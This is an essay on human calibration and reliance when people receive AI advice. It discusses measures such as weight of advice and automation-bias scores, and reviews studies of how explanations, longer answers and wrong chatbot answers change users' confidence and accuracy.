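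The overall figure also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same users behaved the same way with an AI that was right on 60% of cases, they would be 17.5 points overconfident overall. They would look almost perfectly calibrated with an AI that was right on 86% of cases, and would be about six points underconfident with one that was right on 95%. Researchers often choose the number of AI errors, as in the mammography experiment, so the overall figure partly reflects that choice. They should report confidence and accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

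Rational users can still show a large gap between confidence and accuracy on the AI's mistakes, because they can't tell which cases those are. Someone who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time, always follows it and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right still shows 20 points of underconfidence where it was right and 80 points of overconfidence where it was wrong. This user makes good use of the AI's track record but can't spot its individual mistakes. The split measures that inability, which matters because users most need doubt when the AI is wrong.

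In real experiments, too, users can be almost as confident when the AI's advice is wrong as when it is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), three groups received AI advice with different explanations or none. On a scale from one to seven, their average confidence was between 5.80 and 5.86 when the advice was correct, and between 5.59 and 5.76 when it was incorrect. Because these are ratings, researchers can't subtract accuracy from them.

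### When the answer is a joint product

With AI assistance, accuracy depends on both the user and the AI. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* points out that the final product may improve without a proportional improvement in the user's own understanding. Researchers should therefore compare decision confidence with the accuracy of the final answers, and self-confidence with how well users do without the AI.

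Users' confidence in the AI should be compared with the AI's own accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received AI recommendations about whether people were over or under 21. When the AI recommended "under 21", it was right 80.0% of the time, but two groups of participants estimated its accuracy at 62.2% and 58.3% on average.

Interpreting a change in confidence requires knowing how accuracy changed. Suppose an AI raises average decision confidence from 60% to 70%. If accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, users go from five points overconfident to five points underconfident. If accuracy stays at 60%, they go from well calibrated to ten points overconfident.

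Confidence and accuracy can also change independently. In the visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 out of five, respectively. Accuracy improved after the answer but not after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. Someone who measured only confidence would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped and the answer had not.

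AI assistance also changes what the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ means, because researchers designed the ratio for one person who makes a decision and then judges it using the same evidence. When a doctor copies a more skilful AI's answer, d′ reflects the AI's skill, but the doctor's confidence can be based only on their own impression of the scan and whatever the AI displays. The ratio may fall even if the doctor judges their own impressions as well as before.

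It can also rise above 1, its supposed maximum, when people receive more information between the decision and the confidence rating, as Servajean and Servajean note. If a doctor gives an answer, sees the answer of a very accurate AI and only then rates their confidence in their own answer, they can identify most of their mistakes by checking whether the AI agrees.

Wrong advice can have the opposite effect. Pearson and colleagues gave people wrong guidance on half the faces they judged. In the group told that the guidance came from an AI, answers that agreed with it were right about 63% of the time, compared with about 70% for answers that contradicted it. People who felt surer when the guidance agreed with them were therefore surer of the less accurate answers, and could get a low meta-d′ even with good insight into their unaided judgements.

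### How far advice moves people

In the 100-case example, users gave 16 wrong answers when the AI was wrong, but we don't know how many of those cases they would have got right alone. To find out what the AI changed, researchers ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. For quantities, they usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

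If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 13, the doctor gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. The average in such studies is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

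That average may not describe anyone. If seven out of ten doctors kept their first estimate and three adopted the AI's, the average would also be 0.3. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice and found that responses in each clustered at three points, where people declined the advice, compromised or adopted it. One remedy, used in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), is to report how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

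The weight is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI's estimate is 11 days and the doctor moves from 10 to 13, the weight is 3. Some versions of the formula use absolute values, which hide the direction of the change. A doctor who went from 10 days down to 7 after seeing an estimate of 20 would score 0.3, the same as one who went up to 13.

Researchers can use the weight of advice to infer how confident people are in an AI's estimate relative to their own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average the two estimates according to how precise they think each one is, a weight of w means that they consider the AI's estimate w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own. A weight of 0.3 means they consider it 0.43 times as precise, and a weight of 0.5 means they consider the two equally precise. Because the measure is relative, researchers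 can't tell from a rise in the weight whether people have become more confident in the AI or less confident in themselves.

For yes-or-no questions, the weight of advice can only be zero or one, and it has no value if the first answer already matched the AI's. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, use two other measures. In their fact-checking task, participants placed the chance that a claim was true on a slider from 0 to 100%, and could not choose 50%. The researchers subtracted 50, so that a positive number meant "probably true" and a negative one "probably false". If x₁ is the result before the AI's response, x₂ is the result after it, and a is +1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then:

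belief switch = 1 if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

The doctor went from 60% sure that a nodule was harmless to 70% sure that it was suspicious. That leaves a 30% chance that it is harmless, so x goes from +10 to −20. If the AI called the nodule suspicious, a is −1, so the belief shift is +30 and the belief switch is 1, although decision confidence rose by only 10 points.

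Wu and colleagues also sort responses into five patterns. The table illustrates them with an AI that calls the nodule harmless.

| Pattern | Stated chance that the nodule is harmless | Belief shift | Change in decision confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 30% → 70% | +40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement | 70% → 90% | +20 | +20 |
| Weakening | 20% → 40% | +20 | −20 |
| Unchanged | 70% → 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation | 70% → 60% | −10 | −10 |

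Reinforcement and weakening can produce the same belief shift but opposite changes in decision confidence, so movement toward the AI does not show whether people became more or less sure of their answers.

Neither measure shows whether a shift toward the AI's answer was an improvement, because both count it the same whether the AI was right or wrong. People may also misunderstand what the AI said. Wu and colleagues classed 19.3% of responses as deviations, but only 12.2% when they used the position participants thought the AI had taken.

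### Measures of AI influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, bring correctness into the measurement. For each case, they record whether the clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The code 100 means that a clinician was right until wrong advice changed their mind, and 101 means that they kept their correct judgement. Similarly, 011 means that the clinician accepted a correction from the AI, and 010 means that they rejected one. The automation bias score compares the odds of being misled with the odds of resisting:

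automation bias = [n₁₀₀ / (N − n₁₀₀)] ÷ [n₁₀₁ / (N − n₁₀₁)]

Here N is the number of cases and each n is the number with that code. A score well above 1 means that wrong advice misled clinicians more often than they resisted it. The score for "self-anchoring bias" compares 010 with 011 in the same way, and is high when clinicians reject more corrections than they accept. The influence index measures how much closer clinicians moved to the AI. It equals the agreement between their final decisions and the AI, adjusted for chance, minus the same figure for their first judgements.

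Two of the four medical studies analysed with these measures show why simple agreement is misleading. Twelve radiologists reading knee MRI scans ended up agreeing with the AI on 71% of cases, and seven orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays ended up agreeing with a different AI on 72%. The influence index was about zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists, although the X-ray study had only 12 images.

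The radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing the advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two independent judges with those accuracies would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions. The radiologists changed only 6% of their decisions, and their self-anchoring score was 6.94, meaning they rejected far more corrections than they accepted.

Campagner and colleagues also include confidence in their measure of appropriate reliance. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises. When both are wrong and the decision stays wrong, it counts only if confidence falls. This captures effects that decisions alone would miss. But a radiologist who starts at the highest confidence rating can't become more confident, so a correct decision supported by correct advice counts as a failure.

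To correct for chance, the researchers assume that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, which leaves out clinicians who keep the same rating. The radiologists' corrected score was −0.59, which seems to mean that they relied on the AI far less appropriately than chance would predict, but the score may partly reflect ratings that never changed. The measure also counts any rise in confidence as good when the clinician and the AI are right, even if the clinician was already overconfident.

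## Whether more information lowers certainty

People usually become more confident when they receive more information, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Psychologists reported this in the 1960s and 1970s, and several experiments with AI suggest the same. In some of the older experiments, however, people with more information rated themselves more confident but gave wider ranges, which means they were less certain.

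### Experts with more facts than they could use

The best-known example comes from horse racing. In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to finance researchers, Slovic described a study of eight expert handicappers, people who predict races from the horses' records. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they most wanted from a list of 88. They then predicted a series of races, starting with five variables and revising their predictions as they received more.

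Collins reports in *Additional information* that horse-race handicappers given five variables picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Their accuracy stayed at 17% with ten variables and with all 40, but the accuracy they expected rose to 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

The averages hide differences in accuracy among the eight handicappers. Slovic explains in the talk, quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), that with more information three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident, but when they judged races a second time, their rankings changed more if they had more variables.

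The handicappers had first picked the five variables they considered most useful, so it isn't surprising that their accuracy stayed flat when they received the other 35. The large increase in their confidence still needs explaining.

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists increasing amounts of information about a clinical case. Collins reports that their accuracy soon stopped improving while their confidence kept rising.

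Extra information sometimes helps, but by less than people think. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one of them, described in The Health Care Blog's *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for the limits on their ability to combine many facts. An expert who is given 40 facts but can weigh only five or six at once may feel as if all 40 went into the judgement.

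More knowledge can even make people less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score. Half the participants also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because they paid less attention to the statistics and tended to back familiar teams. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

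### Ratings that rise while ranges widen

All of these studies asked people how likely they were to be right, but researchers who asked for ranges found something different. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) had people predict quantities using different amounts of information. Some participants gave a single estimate, and others gave a 90% range, leaving a 5% chance that the true value was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above.

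The ranges people gave were too narrow, which means they were overconfident. With more information, they gave wider ranges and predicted more accurately, and both changes reduced their overconfidence. People with less information made more extreme predictions and appeared more certain of them.

In *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, Peterson and Pitz (1988) measured both confidence and uncertainty in four experiments. They used "confidence" for the belief that a particular prediction is correct, and "uncertainty" for a person's beliefs about which values are possible. With more information, people became more confident in their predictions but less certain about the quantity they were predicting.

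Their explanation is that people use information differently for the two questions. To give a range, people think of different predictions they could make, and each new fact may bring another to mind. To rate their confidence, they start from one prediction and consider whether the conditions seem right for an accurate judgement. Having plenty of information is one of those conditions, so people with more of it feel more confident.

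The experiments offer some support for the second half of this explanation. Confidence rose with the amount of information, especially when the same people made predictions with different amounts and so could notice the difference. Making the task look harder lowered confidence only when the same people saw both easy-looking and hard-looking versions. Confidence ratings seem to depend partly on what people can compare their situation with.

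Both changes can happen at once. Suppose a doctor predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days after an operation. The doctor then reads in an AI summary of the patient's notes that recovery is following the usual course, which supports the estimate. The doctor also reads that the patient got an infection after a previous operation and might qualify for early discharge.

| Days in hospital | Doctor's belief before the summary | Doctor's belief after the summary |
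|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 40% | 50% |
| 7 | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |
| 14 | 0% | 5% |

The doctor's confidence that the answer is six days rises from 40% to 50%, but the doctor's 90% range, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, widens from 5–7 days to 4–12 days. A researcher who asked "How likely is it that your estimate is correct?" would conclude that the summary had made the doctor more confident, and one who asked for the 90% range would conclude that it had made the doctor less confident. Neither would be wrong, because the first question measures only the probability of the doctor's best estimate, and the range also depends on how likely the doctor thinks other values are.

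The doctor in this example is perfectly consistent, but people whose ranges widen on average cannot have been. If Y is the length of stay, probability theory requires that:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | information)] + Var(E[Y | information])

The left side is the variance (a measure of spread) of the doctor's beliefs before the new information. The first term on the right is the average variance afterwards, across everything the doctor might learn. The second term is the variance of the doctor's new best estimate, which can't be negative. New information therefore can't increase the doctor's uncertainty on average, although a particular surprise may.

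Suppose lengths of stay follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 days, so a 90% range is about 16 days wide. If the doctor learns a fact that has a correlation of 0.6 with length of stay, the standard deviation should fall to 5 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 4 days, and the range should shrink to about 13 days.

For this reason, Peterson and Pitz describe the widening as inconsistent with statistical theory. But the theory assumes that the first range was reasonable, and their 1986 participants started with ranges much too narrow to contain the true value nine times in ten. The participants were therefore right to become less certain when they got more information.

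The AI experiments in the rest of this section use questions about single answers or about trust, and none has participants give a range. They could therefore miss the kind of loss of certainty that Peterson and Pitz found.

### Longer and more detailed answers

Language models can easily write a longer answer that is no better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. For the test of length, 179 of them each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came with no explanation, a short one or a long one. For GPT-3.5, typical answer lengths were about 9, 34 and 115 words, respectively.

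Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The data were 25 times more likely if long explanations raised confidence above short ones than if length made no difference. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which measures this and is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.57 without explanations and 0.54 with long ones, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

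The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which participants never saw, helped distinguish correct answers from mistakes, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations did not convey this information to participants.

These figures measure confidence in the AI. Decision confidence probably rose too, because participants who had to answer the exam questions themselves gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. They had little knowledge of their own to use instead. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

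*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) suggests that fluent explanations may also make users feel that they understand the subject better. This experiment can't test for such a rise in self-confidence because participants rated their knowledge of each topic only at the end, after they had seen explanations of every length.

A longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. Wu and colleagues varied the content more directly in an experiment with 304 people. Their low-detail responses had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while the high-detail responses had at least two of each. They also varied how confident the AI sounded, and found no significant evidence that this changed the effect of detail.

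Detail made the responses more persuasive. In the researchers' statistical model, detail more than doubled the odds that a participant would switch sides and moved beliefs about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Participants noticed some of this influence, rating it at 62 out of 100 for detailed responses and 59 for the others.

A shift toward the AI's position can leave people more or less sure of their view. In 28.7% of all responses, participants became surer of a view that the AI shared. In 9.0%, they kept a view that the AI opposed but became less sure of it.

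Accuracy in the fact-checking task rose from 63.3% before the AI's response to 80.0% after it. But the AI was always right in that task, so being persuaded by it could only raise accuracy. The experiment can't show whether people would have given the same weight to two citations and two statistics supporting a false claim.

### Several recommendations instead of one

In the first experiment in *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (Subramanian, 2021), 286 people identified the subjects of 24 images. Some had no help, some saw an AI's best guess, and others saw its five best guesses. Seeing the AI's guesses raised both accuracy and confidence, and five guesses raised both more than one did.

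A later experiment shows that even the order of the suggestions can have a large effect. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) had 201 people label 32 images of plants and animals. Participants first chose from six labels in random order. They then saw the same labels ranked by the AI from most to least likely, and chose again.

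Average accuracy rose from 36% to 54% and average confidence from 43% to 57%, so overconfidence fell from 7 points to 3. This result differs from those of the studies of handicappers and football experts, perhaps because the ranking was much more useful than anything the participants already knew. If they had always chosen the AI's first label, they would have been right 59% of the time.

Participants in the experiment chose a confidence band, and the researchers counted each band as its lowest value, so "80–99%" became 80%. Overconfidence was therefore probably higher than reported, both before and after the ranking. Because everyone saw the ranking, there was no comparison group to show how much people would have improved just from a second look.

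A list can also mislead people. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group worked without AI. The second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

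| AI output | Average length | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 63 words | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 209 words | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | +12.2 points |

The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so the amount of text can't explain why the reasoning was more helpful. When the AI's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw lists followed the AI 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30.4% for those who saw the reasoning.

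Part of the difference may be due to the AI's accuracy. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step but put the right diagnosis first in only 65% of its lists. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although that left fewer cases in which help could make a difference.

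Facts about a patient may lead a doctor to consider more possibilities, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. If so, extra information from an AI may have the opposite effect to the one Peterson and Pitz describe. The experiment measured accuracy and how often radiologists followed the advice, so it doesn't show whether those with lists also felt more certain.

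### Showing how the system reached its answer

Designers often add information about a system's reasoning, hoping that users will notice its mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, it displayed only how much weight it gave to fuel use, travel time and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also displayed its calculations and the expected effects of conditions in the area.

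With the fuller display, students were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They also decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more. We can't infer from the rise in trust whether they felt surer of their individual choices. In two earlier experiments by members of the same group, fuller displays also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. The displays helped people accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice.

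An explanation can help people notice an AI's mistakes, but it can also make them trust the AI too much. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested explanations with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong AI recommendation, once the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility. But they also considered the system more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so it is less certain that trust caused the errors.

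The same explanation may also affect beginners and experts differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI diagnosed 10 correctly. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

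Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% and confidence by 1.5%. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of explanation.

| Added to the AI's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

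Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, it would have to be right more than about 58% of the time for written explanations to do better than the diagnosis alone.

Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. The quality of a written explanation made little difference to how convincing it was. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poorly chosen images. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the version published in Nature Medicine,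 reports that explanations often made lay people more confident whether or not the AI was right.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition themselves. The AI's help raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 points, from 11.5%. Physicians became significantly more confident only when they saw heat maps or written explanations, and then by about three points. Those explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points without any, although that difference could be due to chance.

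The physicians' average confidence rose only slightly and their accuracy did not improve, a pattern similar to the horse-racing study. But written explanations also made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also found that wrong advice barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to medical expertise. But the physicians were so rarely right on their own that their accuracy had little room to fall. Comparing them with 320 medical students who did the same task is a better test. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only on images where the AI was right, which suggests that experience offers some protection against wrong advice.

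### When additions lower confidence

More information from an AI can also make people less confident, most obviously when it contradicts them. Wu and colleagues saw beliefs weaken in 9.0% of cases, which is direct evidence of this because participants rated the same claim before and after the AI's response. The figure excludes people who changed sides and were less sure of their new view than they had been of their old one, as well as people who became less sure after the AI agreed with them.

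An AI's statement of uncertainty can have the same effect. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were much less confident in answers that began with such a statement. The evidence for this drop is very strong, but it is unclear whether more information caused it. Many of these answers also gave reasons why they might be wrong, but others contained only the statement of uncertainty and the answer, and the main comparison includes both kinds.

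Other decreases appear only in certain groups. In the plant and animal experiment, Subramanian and colleagues gave half the participants the AI's probability for each label. This made no significant difference to confidence overall, but participants who said they knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) describes a survey in which explanations raised confidence in an AI's classifications in every age group except the over-55s, whose confidence started low and fell further. Both findings are weak evidence that the added information itself caused doubt, because the groups may differ in many other ways.

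Slovic set up the handicapping study to investigate the stress of information overload, in which people receive more than they can take in, but all eight experts became more confident. *Cognitive Overload and the Evaluation of Risky Alternatives* suggests that the effect of overload on confidence depends on how the information is presented. When there is too much to hold in memory, people have to rely on a sample of it. In that study, they underestimated how much the values varied when the information was in analogue form, and overestimated it when it was in numbers. Someone who underestimates the variation will tend to be too certain, so overload could raise or lower confidence. The study did not involve AI, and it measured people's estimates of variation, which may not match how confident they feel.

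Disagreement between several AI advisers should lower confidence more reliably. For a yes-or-no question, the justified drop is easy to calculate if, for example, the user has no opinion of their own, each AI is right 80% of the time, and the AIs make mistakes independently.

| Advice the user sees | How often it happens | Chance that the majority answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| One AI's answer | Always | 80% |
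| Two AIs agree | 68% | 94% |
| Two AIs disagree | 32% | 50% |
| Three AIs agree | 52% | 98% |
| Two AIs against one | 48% | 80% |

When a user consults a second AI, their confidence should fall from 80% to 50% in the roughly one-third of cases where the two AIs disagree, and rise to 94% in the rest. These changes cancel out, so average confidence should stay at 80%. A third AI makes the majority answer more reliable, so average confidence should then rise to about 90%. If the first two AIs agree and the third contradicts them, the user's confidence should fall from 94% to 80%, the same level as after consulting one AI.

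These calculations describe how a rational user would respond. The AI experiments described above can't show whether real users do the same, because each participant had advice from only one system. Users could also overestimate how independent the systems are, since models trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes. If three systems always made the same mistakes, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one system's answer, and a user who became 98% sure would be overconfident by 18 points.

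## Confidence when an AI answer is available but wrong

A single wrong answer from an AI can make people much more confident than they would be with no answer, and much less willing to say "I don't know". The clearest evidence comes from the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

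### The film questions

In Study 1a, participants who could send each question to the model before answering abstained on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for those without AI. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b, participants who asked for advice saw one of three recorded answers to that question, chosen at random. Participants in that study abstained on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

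Three larger experiments added payments for accuracy, and participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for participants without AI and the second is for those with it.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Abstained | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported | Not asked |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported | Not asked |
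| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | Not asked |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | Not asked |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | Not asked |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | Not asked |

Without payment, participants in Study 2 were about two and a half times as confident with AI as without it, but about a third as accurate. If we read their ratings as probabilities, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while people with AI were overconfident by 66 percentage points.

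The drop in abstention explains little of the rise in confidence. Even if participants without AI had rated their confidence at zero whenever they abstained, their average for the questions they answered would be about 36, still far below 76.

Participants with AI asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so the figure of 76 may mostly reflect their confidence in the AI.

Press accounts have combined figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), repeats the figures for "I don't know" answers and accuracy. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, which did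 not measure confidence. The accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups from the later studies, and the confidence figures come from Study 2 alone.

No group of participants showed all three changes. In Study 2, abstention fell from 17% to 1%. The initial 17% may have been so low because the confidence question encouraged people to guess.

### Payment and unrequested advice

Marcoccia and colleagues expected payment to make people abstain more often, and expected access to AI to weaken this effect. The prediction about AI failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, where paid participants saw a reminder of the stakes at every question, payment raised abstention by nine points without AI and six points with it. In Study 2, where participants read about the payments only once, payment did not significantly raise abstention with or without AI.

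Payment had a clearer effect on how often people asked for the advice. In Study 2, paid participants asked for it on 4.9 questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment also made participants with AI more accurate in every experiment but hardly changed their confidence. They were still less accurate than participants without AI.

Relying on the AI could cost participants money. With ten cents gained for each right answer and ten cents lost for each wrong one, the average paid participant in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents over six questions with AI and about 7 cents without it, while someone who abstained every time would have lost nothing.

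In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries sometimes do in search results. Among unpaid participants, abstention fell from 35% to 1%, about the same result as when participants had to ask for the advice. The similarity is unsurprising because unpaid participants in Study 3 had asked for advice on almost every question.

Unpaid participants in Study 4 got only 7% of the questions right, little better than the score of about 6% they would have got by copying every recorded answer in full. Copying would have scored above zero because one of the 18 answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, counted as correct.

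### Was it reasonable to believe the AI?

Someone who has found chatbots to be right most of the time has a good reason to accept a chatbot's answer to a question they can't answer themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the fall in abstention can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because their AI was usually wrong. But whether it is reasonable to trust advice depends on what a person knows at the time, and the participants could not have known in advance that the model would fail on these questions.

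The researchers' stronger argument is that the AI also led people to give up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. If it had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed at about 28%, but it fell to 10%.

Participants asked for the advice less often when money was at stake, which also suggests that some of them doubted it. The advice was free, so anyone who considered it reliable should have asked for it at least as often. Replacing a correct answer can still be reasonable, because a person who is 40% sure of their own answer should switch to one they think is 80% likely to be right.

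Another objection is that better models would have given better advice. The researchers put the six questions to three stronger models in July 2026 and published one set of answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the researchers' answer key, and missed only the question about the car Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers reply that they wanted to isolate how an unreliable answer affects people's behaviour, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

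That is a good defence of their findings about abstention, but it limits what we can conclude from the confidence ratings. If participants had copied answers that were right five times out of six, an average confidence of 76% would have been slightly too low. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right.

People sometimes rely too little on AI advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in skill and confidence. The advice improved their performance, but by less than it could have, because they gave their own judgement too much weight. Participants in the film experiments may have deferred more because many had no firm answer of their own.

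### A chatbot that was right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when an AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Each trial was one puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

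Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation in both cases. This let the researchers separate the effect of having an AI from the effect of the AI being right.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had access to the chatbot and solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These averages include the many puzzles on which they didn't consult it. If the chatbot made no difference on those, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

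People who consulted the chatbot accepted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning. Nave gives the example of using a calculator in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

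Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. The researchers count all of these cases as surrender, but some may have had other causes. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make without help, so some participants would have made them anyway. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

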